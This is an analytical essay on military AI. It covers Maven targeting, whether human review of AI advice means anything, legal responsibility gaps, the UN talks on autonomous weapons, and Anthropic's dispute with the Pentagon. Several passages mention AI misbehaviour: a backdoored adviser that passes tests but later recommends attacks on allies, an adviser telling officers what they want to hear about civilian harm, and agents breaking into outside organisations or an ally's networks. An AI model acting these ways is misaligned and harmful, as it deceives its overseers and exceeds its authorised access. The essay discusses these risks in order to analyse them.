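The use of AI in the American campaign against Iran in 2026 is better established than its effects. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer testified that the Maven Smart System had sped up targeting there. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a Bloomberg report, say the system helped get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and that such software was a key part of how the United States struck thousands of targets in a short time.

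They also describe an earlier result from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which twenty people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is an impressive saving in staff, but some of those 2,000 people could probably also have noticed a mistake.

The role of language models is less clear. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants Congress to regulate military AI, cites press reports that the military used Anthropic's language model, Claude, inside Maven during the campaign. Rosen and Anderson-Samways likewise say only that Claude is "reportedly" part of Maven. Neither account describes what the model contributed to a particular strike, how long anyone spent checking its output, or how often it was wrong. Both accounts would fit a model that summarises reports for an analyst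 or one that ranks buildings to bomb.

ARI also says that the operations produced documented targeting errors, citing a letter of 11 March in which senators pressed the Secretary of War about the bombing of a school and other civilian casualties. The errors may well be real, but that doesn't show that AI caused them. An outdated map or a badly maintained database can put a school on a target list without any AI. To find the cause, investigators would need to know what the software recommended, what data it used, and what the person who approved the strike saw.

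Maven has had at least one known failure of this kind. According to ARI, the system's image recognition had been trained mainly on data from the American war in Afghanistan. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the Americans tried to use it to track refugees, but it was of little use until engineers added satellite images of Ukraine. A subtler failure might go unnoticed for longer, particularly if analysts were approving hundreds of targets a day.

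### Is advice the neglected risk?

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that American policy focuses on the wrong systems. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that only recommends targets. They think policymakers assume that such software leaves human judgment intact, and so have paid it little attention. In their view, the software narrows the choices "before the human enters" the decision.

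An AI adviser could fail in several ways. An enemy might corrupt its training data, or plant a hidden trigger so that it behaves normally in tests but later recommends attacks on allied forces. The adviser might also give officers the answers they want, such as a low estimate of civilian harm when an accurate one would complicate the mission. Officers who rely on it for long enough may lose the skill to do the analysis themselves.

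Most of this is a warning about what could happen. The memo fairly says that the technical failures have appeared in experiments with advanced models and could plausibly affect military operations. The word "neglected" is only partly right. As Kahn and colleagues point out, the Political Declaration on military AI calls on states to train personnel against automation bias, and a 2025 draft from the UN talks on autonomous weapons calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" it. Governments have noticed the human side of the problem, at least on paper, but have done less about AI advisers that are themselves faulty or compromised.

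The same software is less dangerous when a person can refuse its advice than when it can attack by itself, because without a reviewer all of these failures would lead directly to strikes. The West Point cadets usually kept a right answer when the AI contradicted it, and even a mediocre reviewer can notice that the software has started recommending allied bases as targets. But the case for a reviewer is weaker if having one persuades commanders to use software they would otherwise have rejected.

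In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Lauren Kahn (2025) agrees that putting a person in front of a machine can create a false sense of security, but she also thinks that human control is sometimes a mistake. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the pilot remains responsible, but the Navy tells him to keep his hands off the stick because the flight computer handles the launch better and a manual correction makes a crash more likely.

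She would rely on testing, doctrine and training, and argues that armed forces are well placed to use them because they control their personnel so closely. These methods work for the catapult, for example, because the Navy has launched aircraft many times under similar conditions and everyone can see when a launch fails. But in targeting, nobody may ever find out whether the man in a bombed house was a militant, so an armed force may have no reliable way to learn whether the software or the analyst was more accurate.

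Rosen and Anderson-Samways make two useful proposals: a named person should answer for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force, and systems should keep records that auditors can read. They also want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage, but this will achieve little without enough staff.

### Five seconds to decide

ARI proposes that Congress pass a law giving a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, provided that they notified Congress, and the law would exempt defensive systems that must respond without delay.

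ARI bases its five-second figure on research into how quickly people can make sense of a situation, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars and a Canadian report on telling friend from foe. ARI says people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven. It calls five seconds a lower bound and admits that time alone does not guarantee real oversight.

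Its own evidence suggests that five seconds is too short. In the same passage, it says that with ten seconds or less, as in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, an operator can't process and override a recommendation, so the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless. By that standard, a force could obey the new law and still have no meaningful control. (ARI says that the Patriot operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds. Ding's figure is about a minute, and even that was not enough.)

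The rule also applies only to autonomous attacks, so it would not cover software that just recommends targets. Even if Congress extended it to such software, the 20 seconds that Abraham's source described would be four times the five-second minimum. The rule sets no separate limit on the number of decisions, so an analyst who spends five seconds on each target could approve 720 in an hour.

A short delay could still be useful in a few cases. The Patriot launcher that destroyed the F-18 fired as soon as it became ready, although the officer who gave the order did not intend to attack. A five-second pause with a clear warning might have given the crew time to notice. But the law would need to specify whether the weapon fires or holds its fire if nobody responds before the pause ends. The rule requires human approval only if the weapon holds its fire; otherwise it just delays an automatic attack.

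For targets chosen hours in advance, a better rule would cap the number of strikes each reviewer may approve in a day and require access to the underlying evidence. Testers could also slip known errors into the target list and count how many the reviewers catch. This would give the force an estimate of *c*, the chance of catching an error, which it cannot get from timing the reviews.

### Why advisers tend to become actors

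Even careful review may not last, because its disadvantages grow as the software improves. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that people will keep turning AI tools into agents. He is responding to a proposal from the early 2010s by the researcher Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky pointed out that a tool and an agent can share the same first step, calculating the best action. The tool then explains the result to a user, while the agent carries out the action. He found this reassuring because programmers could choose the safe version. But it also means that they may need to change only the last step to turn a tool into an agent.

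Gwern's first argument is about speed, and he bases it on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a human check takes up a share *h* of the total time, and software makes everything else *k* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

The overall speedup can never exceed 1/*h*, however large *k* becomes. Suppose it takes ten hours to find and strike a target, and one of those hours is human review. If software cuts the other nine hours to six minutes, the whole process takes 66 minutes, which is about nine times faster. Review still takes an hour, but it has gone from 10% of the total time to 91%. If a commander then cuts the review to five minutes, the process becomes another six times faster.

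Competition adds to the pressure to drop the human check, since a side that drops it can act sooner than one that keeps it. A shortage of people adds to it too. Gwern notes that the US Air Force has struggled to recruit and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones. Jamming a radio link can remove the choice altogether, because a system that only advises is useless when its advice can't reach anyone.

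He also uses the history of "advanced chess", in which people and programs play as a team. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, he says, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The example suits tasks with clear results. A chess team knows within hours whether it lost and can usually work out which move was responsible. An armed force that can't judge the results of its strikes this reliably may remove the human reviewer long before the software is good enough to work without one, or keep the reviewer long after she has stopped helping.

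Gwern's second argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to examine and what to try next. He adds that an agent can always match a tool by declining to act. That holds only if the agent has learned when to decline, and its mistakes while learning could do great harm in war. Language models are also evidence against the strongest version of his claim, since they acquired much of their ability by predicting text that others had collected. Still, his point applies well to intelligence work, where an adviser that can turn a camera towards a suspicious truck will usually give better advice than one that waits for pictures. Armed forces may therefore let AI advisers choose what information to gather well before letting them act on it autonomously, and the agents the Pentagon has announced seem to fit this pattern.

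Several things hold the tendency back. Gwern himself lists legal regulation, fear of rare disasters, and the worry that one fault or hack could affect a whole fleet of drones. Kahn expects the usual bureaucratic delays. Companies can set conditions on the use of their models, but ARI's account of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon suggests that a determined customer will resist them. The Pentagon preferred keeping the model's full capabilities to accepting the safeguards Anthropic wanted to preserve.

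Physical delays may be a more dependable limit on the pressure to remove human review. If an aircraft needs an hour to reach the target, an analyst can review the evidence while it flies, so removing her would save no time. The pressure is much greater when the weapon is already in position, as with missile defence, attacks on computer networks, or an armed drone circling overhead.

Under strong pressure, a military may move a system from advising to acting without ever appearing to decide to. It might cut human review from an hour to five minutes, then to a chance to object, and justify each cut by the system's good record. But that record would date from when people checked the system more carefully than they will after the cut.

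## How law classifies a system that acts, and who answers for it

When a new technology appears, lawyers usually decide which familiar thing it most resembles and apply the same rules. The choice matters a great deal for a machine that attacks on its own, because international humanitarian law (the law of war) treats weapons and soldiers very differently. Lawyers judge a weapon by its design and effects but a soldier by his actions, and the law relies on armies to train their soldiers and punish offenders.

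In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2018) compares autonomous weapon systems to weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals, and concludes that none of these comparisons fits.

Whether the law treats a machine as a weapon or as a soldier can determine whether the machine is lawful under the rule of distinction, which requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians. If it is a weapon, it is enough that someone can use it in a way that respects the rule, for example against radars in an empty desert. A soldier must be able to tell fighters from civilians by itself, which Crootof thought no machine could yet do.

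People on both sides of the debate compare killer robots to soldiers or to weapons, depending on which suits their argument. Supporters of a ban describe them as soldiers without mercy, then argue that states can ban them as they have banned other weapons. Opponents reply that a commander can use them lawfully, like any weapon, and add that they will behave better than tired or vengeful soldiers. Crootof admits that she has switched between the comparisons herself.

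### Weapon, soldier, child, animal

The weapon analogy works for most systems in use today, as Crootof accepts. International law forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or that nobody can aim at a military target, and treaties ban some weapons, such as lasers designed to blind. An autonomous weapon can comply with all of these rules. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to review the legality of each new weapon before fielding it.

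Crootof objects that the analogy plays down the machine's capacity for independent action. This causes four problems:

- **Testing.** The machine's behaviour depends partly on its surroundings, so reviewers have to try it in many settings and approve it only for similar ones. That is fairly easy for a system that will stay in outer space, but hard for a vehicle that may go anywhere.
- **Change.** A review assumes that somebody will notice any important change before the weapon returns to the field. A system that learns in the field may become quite different from the one the reviewers approved.
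- **Guilt.** War crimes generally require intent or recklessness. Someone who fields a machine in good faith does not become a criminal when it unexpectedly destroys a hospital.
- **Distance.** More time and space can separate a person's decision to use force from the death that results.

Landmines raise most of these problems too. A soldier who lays mines lawfully is not a war criminal if one of them kills a child years later. Crootof reserves the word "autonomous" for systems that select targets using information they gather, which excludes landmines because they respond predictably to a preset trigger. Her definition therefore includes some of the unpredictability that comes from learning. The only problem she raises that mines do not share is that a system can change in the field. To address it, she considers short deployments, regular evaluations and reboots, or a ban on learning to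 select targets while in use. A state could impose any of these without reclassifying the weapon.

The combatant analogy draws attention to training and to the fact that commanders cannot prevent every violation, but it assumes that the combatant is a person. A soldier can use common sense and his experience of society to apply a general rule about surrender to a situation nobody described to him, while a program has only its code and data. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed software that would block a weapon from firing unless the law permitted the shot, but Crootof points out that this assumes programmers can write down an answer for every contingency.

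The doctrine of command responsibility does not work for machines. It holds a commander guilty if she knew or had reason to know of her subordinates' crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A machine cannot commit a war crime, because it has no criminal intent, and a commander cannot usefully punish it.

Child soldiers also act independently without being fully answerable for their acts, but the law leaves no gap in responsibility. A commander who uses a child soldier commits a war crime by doing so, and Crootof thinks the commander should also be liable for whatever the child does. The ban exists to protect children from war, though, and that reason doesn't apply to drones.

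The difference in purpose matters less than Crootof suggests. States could make it a crime to deploy a certain kind of weapon, and whoever deployed it would be guilty regardless of what the weapon did. Some gaps in responsibility therefore exist partly because states have chosen not to close them. Crootof also thinks a ban on autonomous weapons is unlikely, and this practical objection is better.

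Crootof considers animals the best match for AI systems that act on their own. An army can train an animal but cannot teach it the law of war, and limits its use because it may behave unpredictably. During the Second World War, Soviet trainers taught dogs to carry explosives under German tanks, but they used Soviet tanks for the training. Those ran on diesel and the German ones on petrol, so on the battlefield the dogs looked for the familiar smell of Soviet tanks. In AI systems, this kind of failure is called distribution shift. There is almost no law on animal combatants that lawyers could apply to AI. The only mention of animals in armed conflict that Crootof finds in the treaties is a ban on attaching booby traps to them or their carcasses.

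Unlike the weapon analogy, the comparisons with soldiers, children and animals also miss that people can change how independently an autonomous weapon acts. An operator can switch it to a mode that requires approval, and a hacker can take it over completely, but nobody can adjust a soldier's independence like this. An autonomous weapon may also have no single body, since it could be a network of sensors and drones or malicious software.

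Crootof wants new law to supplement the existing rules. It would set standards for training and reviewing these systems, and make states strictly liable for the harm the systems cause, so that victims could claim compensation without proving anyone at fault. She suggests a "Convention on Certain Unconventional Warfighters" in *Weapon, Combatant, Child, Animal*, a shorter version of the argument published by Just Security.

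These proposals weaken the tool analogy less than Crootof's conclusion implies, because states already accept strict liability for some dangerous objects. Under a 1972 convention, a country that launches a satellite must pay for any damage the satellite does on the ground. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars and eventually received 3 million, and nobody had to decide whether the satellite was an agent. But Crootof does undermine an assumption that often accompanies the tool analogy, that the person using a tool controls what it does and can be blamed for it.

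### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias gave the gap its name in a 2004 paper on machines that learn. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person has enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. The makers and users of ordinary machines have this control, because the machines follow rules that people wrote.
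3. A machine that keeps learning in use follows rules that it acquired itself, and neither its maker nor its user can predict what they will be.
4. So it is unfair to hold the maker or the user responsible for what such a machine does.

Matthias thought that society would have to give up these machines or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility no longer covered everything they did.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines a weapon controlled by sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks who would be to blame.

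1. An army can fight justly only if someone can answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The candidates are the programmer, the commander and the machine.
3. The programmer is not responsible if he warned buyers that the machine might make its own choices.
4. The commander is not responsible, because her orders influence what the machine does but don't determine it.
5. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
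6. So armies should not use such weapons.

Matthias's argument depends on learning, particularly learning that continues in use. It is weaker for a model that has stopped learning, because testers can at least examine its final form. Sparrow's argument depends on a degree of independence that no weapon had in 2007. The Harpy, for example, has no reasons of its own for attacking a radar.

Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* lists possible points of agreement at the UN talks on autonomous weapons, including that the law of war places obligations on states, warring parties and individuals, not on machines. That rules out blaming the machine, but it doesn't show that a particular person is to blame, since civilians may die even when everyone meets their obligations. In March 2026, the chair of the talks, Robert in den Bosch, referred to "supposed accountability gaps"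 that some states want new rules to bridge, according to ThePrint.

### Replies to the argument

Marcus Schulzke replied in 2013 that responsibility can be shared along the chain of command, whereas Sparrow eliminates the candidates one at a time, as if one person had to bear all of it. The Patriot shootdowns fit Schulzke's reply well. Officials had left a known fault in the software, testers' findings had not reached the training courses, and officers gave orders without understanding what the launchers would do. But dividing blame among so many people can leave each with too little to act on, and there is no blame to divide if everybody took reasonable care.

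Another reply is that a commander is liable for the decision to deploy the weapon. It denies Matthias's claim that she must be able to predict the machine's behaviour, if that means each particular act. Suppose testers tell her that each munition has a 2% chance of hitting civilians instead of its target. If she launches 100, the chance that at least one hits civilians is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

and on average two will. She doesn't know which two, but an artillery officer does not know exactly where each shell will land either. If the military gain did not justify the expected civilian harm, she acted wrongly when she gave the order, whatever the munitions then did.

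Sparrow anticipated the comparison with artillery and answers that a shell makes no choices. This difference seems to matter less than whether anyone knows the error rate. If the munitions fail in a desert because engineers trained them in a forest, and nobody warned the commander, the 2% figure was false and it is unfair to blame her. Whoever approved the munitions for the desert is then responsible instead, provided they could have found the problem.

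A recent case from Ukraine suggests that commanders will often remain answerable. In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians sheltering at a petrol station in the southeast of the country. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. warns of 'moral red line' on killer robots* (2026), the drone had a powerful computer with pretrained target categories and no antenna for a pilot to steer it. People had programmed it to fly to the petrol station, where its software most likely chose the final target. The missing antenna is much better evidence of an autonomous attack than a manufacturer's claim, although it does not show how the software classified its target. But someone sent an armed drone, which nobody could call back, to a place where civilians were likely to be, and investigators could question that decision without understanding the software.

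Some lawyers would extend criminal law to cover more of these decisions. Crootof cites Jens David Ohlin, who proposes graduated levels of liability for commanders who deploy machines that then commit war crimes, and Geoffrey Corn, who would make the official who procured a weapon responsible for what it does. Crootof opposes punishing negligence, arguing that commanders should not go to prison for something they could neither predict nor prevent. Her objection is strong when a weapon's flaw was hidden, but weaker when the commander ignored a warning.

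In a 2016 paper, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reject Sparrow's starting point. They argue that there need not be someone to blame for every wrongful death, as long as the weapon meets a justified standard of reliability. Engineers build bridges to such standards, and people accept that a very small number may fail without anyone having done wrong. The comparison works less well for the people at risk, because drivers benefit from the bridge they cross, while civilians under attack had no say in how much risk was acceptable.

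In a 2023 article, the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller says critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees clearly, reasons well and controls his anger. Real soldiers often do none of these things, so he thinks a machine might follow the law of war at least as well as they do. His argument is mainly about whether soldiers or machines make better decisions, but it also challenges the assumption that somebody usually answers for a wrongful death when a person pulls the trigger.

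In 2015, the human crew of an American aircraft fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, and said the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional. Crootof's accountability problem therefore existed before autonomous weapons. But investigators could still question a crew, and the military could discipline commanders, which would not be true in the same way if software had selected the building.

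Nathan Gabriel Wood, also writing in 2023, argues that the responsibility objection does not apply to autonomous weapons as a class, since the term covers a wide range of systems and the objection fails for many of them. This seems right. An operator who sends a Harpy over an area containing only enemy radars knows what it looks for, where, and for how long, so Matthias's claim about prediction is largely false in that case. Wood's reply does not refute the argument for systems that are both hard to predict and free to act widely, but few weapons in service are both.

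Some gap in responsibility remains, because no one deserves punishment if everyone involved took reasonable care and the machine still killed people in a way nobody could have expected. Strict liability would not change this, but it would ensure that the victims were paid. At present they often depend on a government's goodwill. In 1996, eight years after the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, the United States paid the families of those killed $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

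### Whether initiative strengthens the argument

A commander who uses a trained recogniser knows that it might mistake a bus for a missile launcher, though not when, and testers can estimate how often. An AI agent, however, may take a kind of action that nobody thought to test for. A commander who orders an agent to find a hostage has accepted the risk that it will pick the wrong truck, but it is much harder to claim that she accepted the risk that it would break into an ally's computers, and there is no intelligence officer to answer for the break-in instead. An agent's initiative therefore supports Sparrow's claim that a commander's orders do not determine what the machine does, even if the agent's model is frozen.

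The effect is smaller than it first appears, because somebody gave the agent the software tools and network access it used and chose to let it find its own methods. The more freedom that person allowed the agent, the less they can object to its using that freedom.

The excuse that nobody could have foreseen an act also gets weaker over time. Agents from leading AI companies broke into outside organisations in 2026, so anyone who has since given an agent similar access had been warned. Recklessness depends on what a person knew, so publishing such incidents makes it easier to hold later users responsible. But if an armed force classifies its agents' failures, the next commander may be able to say truthfully that she didn't know of any.

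### What the present rules cover

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon by its autonomy alone. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve every attack, though people often think it does. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, with exceptions such as supervised systems that defend bases and ships.

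The directive deals with learning mainly through testing. After a change to a system, testers must check that its safety features still work, and any new operating state may need its own tests. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environments differ substantially from those that officials approved. This approach works much better for a model that engineers retrain between missions than for a system that changes in use, because no one submits a new version of that system for testing. The rule on autonomous weapons does not cover software that only recommends targets.

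The UN expert group adopted its own description of lethal autonomous weapon systems in September 2026. It covers a combination of weapons and technology that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and causing loss of life without intervention by a human operator. Aurel Sari explains in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that two choices of wording make the description very broad. Earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated, but the adopted text requires only that they operate together. The text also defines a system by what it can do, so a sensor that might feed data to an autonomous weapon could count as part of one. States might then have to conduct weapons reviews of equipment that is not a weapon.

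Diplomats have argued most about how much human involvement to require. The December 2025 draft of CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", on which Davidovic bases her case against some AI agents. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had asked states whether humans could exercise such control before a system selects its target. If they can, a commander might satisfy the rule by choosing where and when the system operates, much as a Harpy's operator does, but if they can't, the rule would exclude most of the weapons it was meant to regulate.

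The chair later moved the phrase from the part of the draft on existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. That move suggests a new duty. But when the group finished its work, Turkey stated for the record that it understood the references to human judgment and control as neither setting a new legal standard nor requiring constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript. States can therefore support the same wording while disagreeing about whether it changes the law.

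Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text affirms the need for human control and judgment but drops references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The organisation blames states including Russia and the United States for demanding changes that weakened parts many others had backed. The deleted words mattered most for trained systems. Engineers wrote the rules of a homing missile, so a person can stay in control of it without asking for an explanation of its behaviour. With a trained system, an army might need to test predictability to find out whether its commanders have any real control.

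The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had asked states to keep those requirements. ICRC (2026) connects them to the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks, since an attacker who cannot anticipate a weapon's effects cannot limit those effects as required by law.

| Rule or proposal | What brings a system under it | Autonomy | Learning | Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 review | It is a new weapon | Not needed | No special rule | No special rule |
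| Directive 3000.09 | It can select and attack targets without further human action | Yes | Through retesting after changes | No special rule |
| UN expert text, September 2026 | It can identify, select and attack targets, with loss of life, without an operator's intervention | Yes | Little, after the cuts | No special rule |
| ICRC's proposed bans | It is an autonomous weapon that is unpredictable or targets people | Yes | Through unpredictability | Through unpredictability |

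Most of these rules apply to a system because it is autonomous, and none singles out systems that act on their own initiative. The UN text concerns lethal weapons, so it also does not cover an agent that breaks into a foreign ministry's network and harms nobody. Yet such a break-in could start a crisis more easily than some attacks the text covers.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The expert group's text went to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a mandate to spend two more years developing an instrument, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. Anews reported that the expert group will make recommendations about the instrument's legal status, which could include a binding protocol.

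Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. By September, 76 states favoured negotiating a binding agreement, and Human Rights Watch says 70 of them were parties to the convention. An Associated Press report carried by WFTV says 128 countries have ratified the convention, so those 70 are a majority. But the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

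*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and his account relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. The proposed "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still gave states a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

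Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS as reporting that the United States also opposed binding rules. Løvold says both countries gradually weakened the text during the week, but he attributes the final objections to Russia alone.

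The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument immediately. It wants such an instrument to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the others. It also urged states to act on an October resolution by a UN General Assembly committee, in which 163 states called for negotiations, according to Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible.

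The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" may matter less than the need for consensus. Even under a mandate to negotiate, Russia or the United States could have blocked the result two years later. States that want a treaty could instead negotiate one among themselves, as governments did for landmines in 1997 after similar frustration with this convention. Russia and the United States never joined the landmine treaty, and they would probably stay out of this one too. But the treaty could still define which weapons are unacceptable and bind the countries that signed it, including some that buy or host such weapons.

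### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A company can also restrict a system by contract. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic refused to allow the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded that the company permit all lawful uses.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. He objected to autonomous weapons because current AI models, as learned systems, were not reliable enough to run them. He did not argue that such weapons were wrong in principle, and said they might prove critical to national defence. Anthropic's two exclusions did not cover advice, so an officer could still have used Claude to help choose targets.

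The Pentagon said it did not want to use AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that operated without human involvement, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful missions the armed forces could carry out. That argument has some merit, because elected governments, unlike companies, answer to voters for how they fight. But Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, so a promise to obey the law would not have ruled them out.

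On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. The same day, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The agreement bars using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This adds little to the existing rules, because the directive requires appropriate human judgment but not approval of each attack. OpenAI also said it would run its models only in the cloud, which would at least keep them off the weapons themselves.

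Anthropic sued in March, and on 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation, made under a different law, while it considered Anthropic's challenge. As of those rulings, the company was barred from Pentagon contracts but could keep working with other agencies. Neither court decided whether language models are reliable enough to control weapons.
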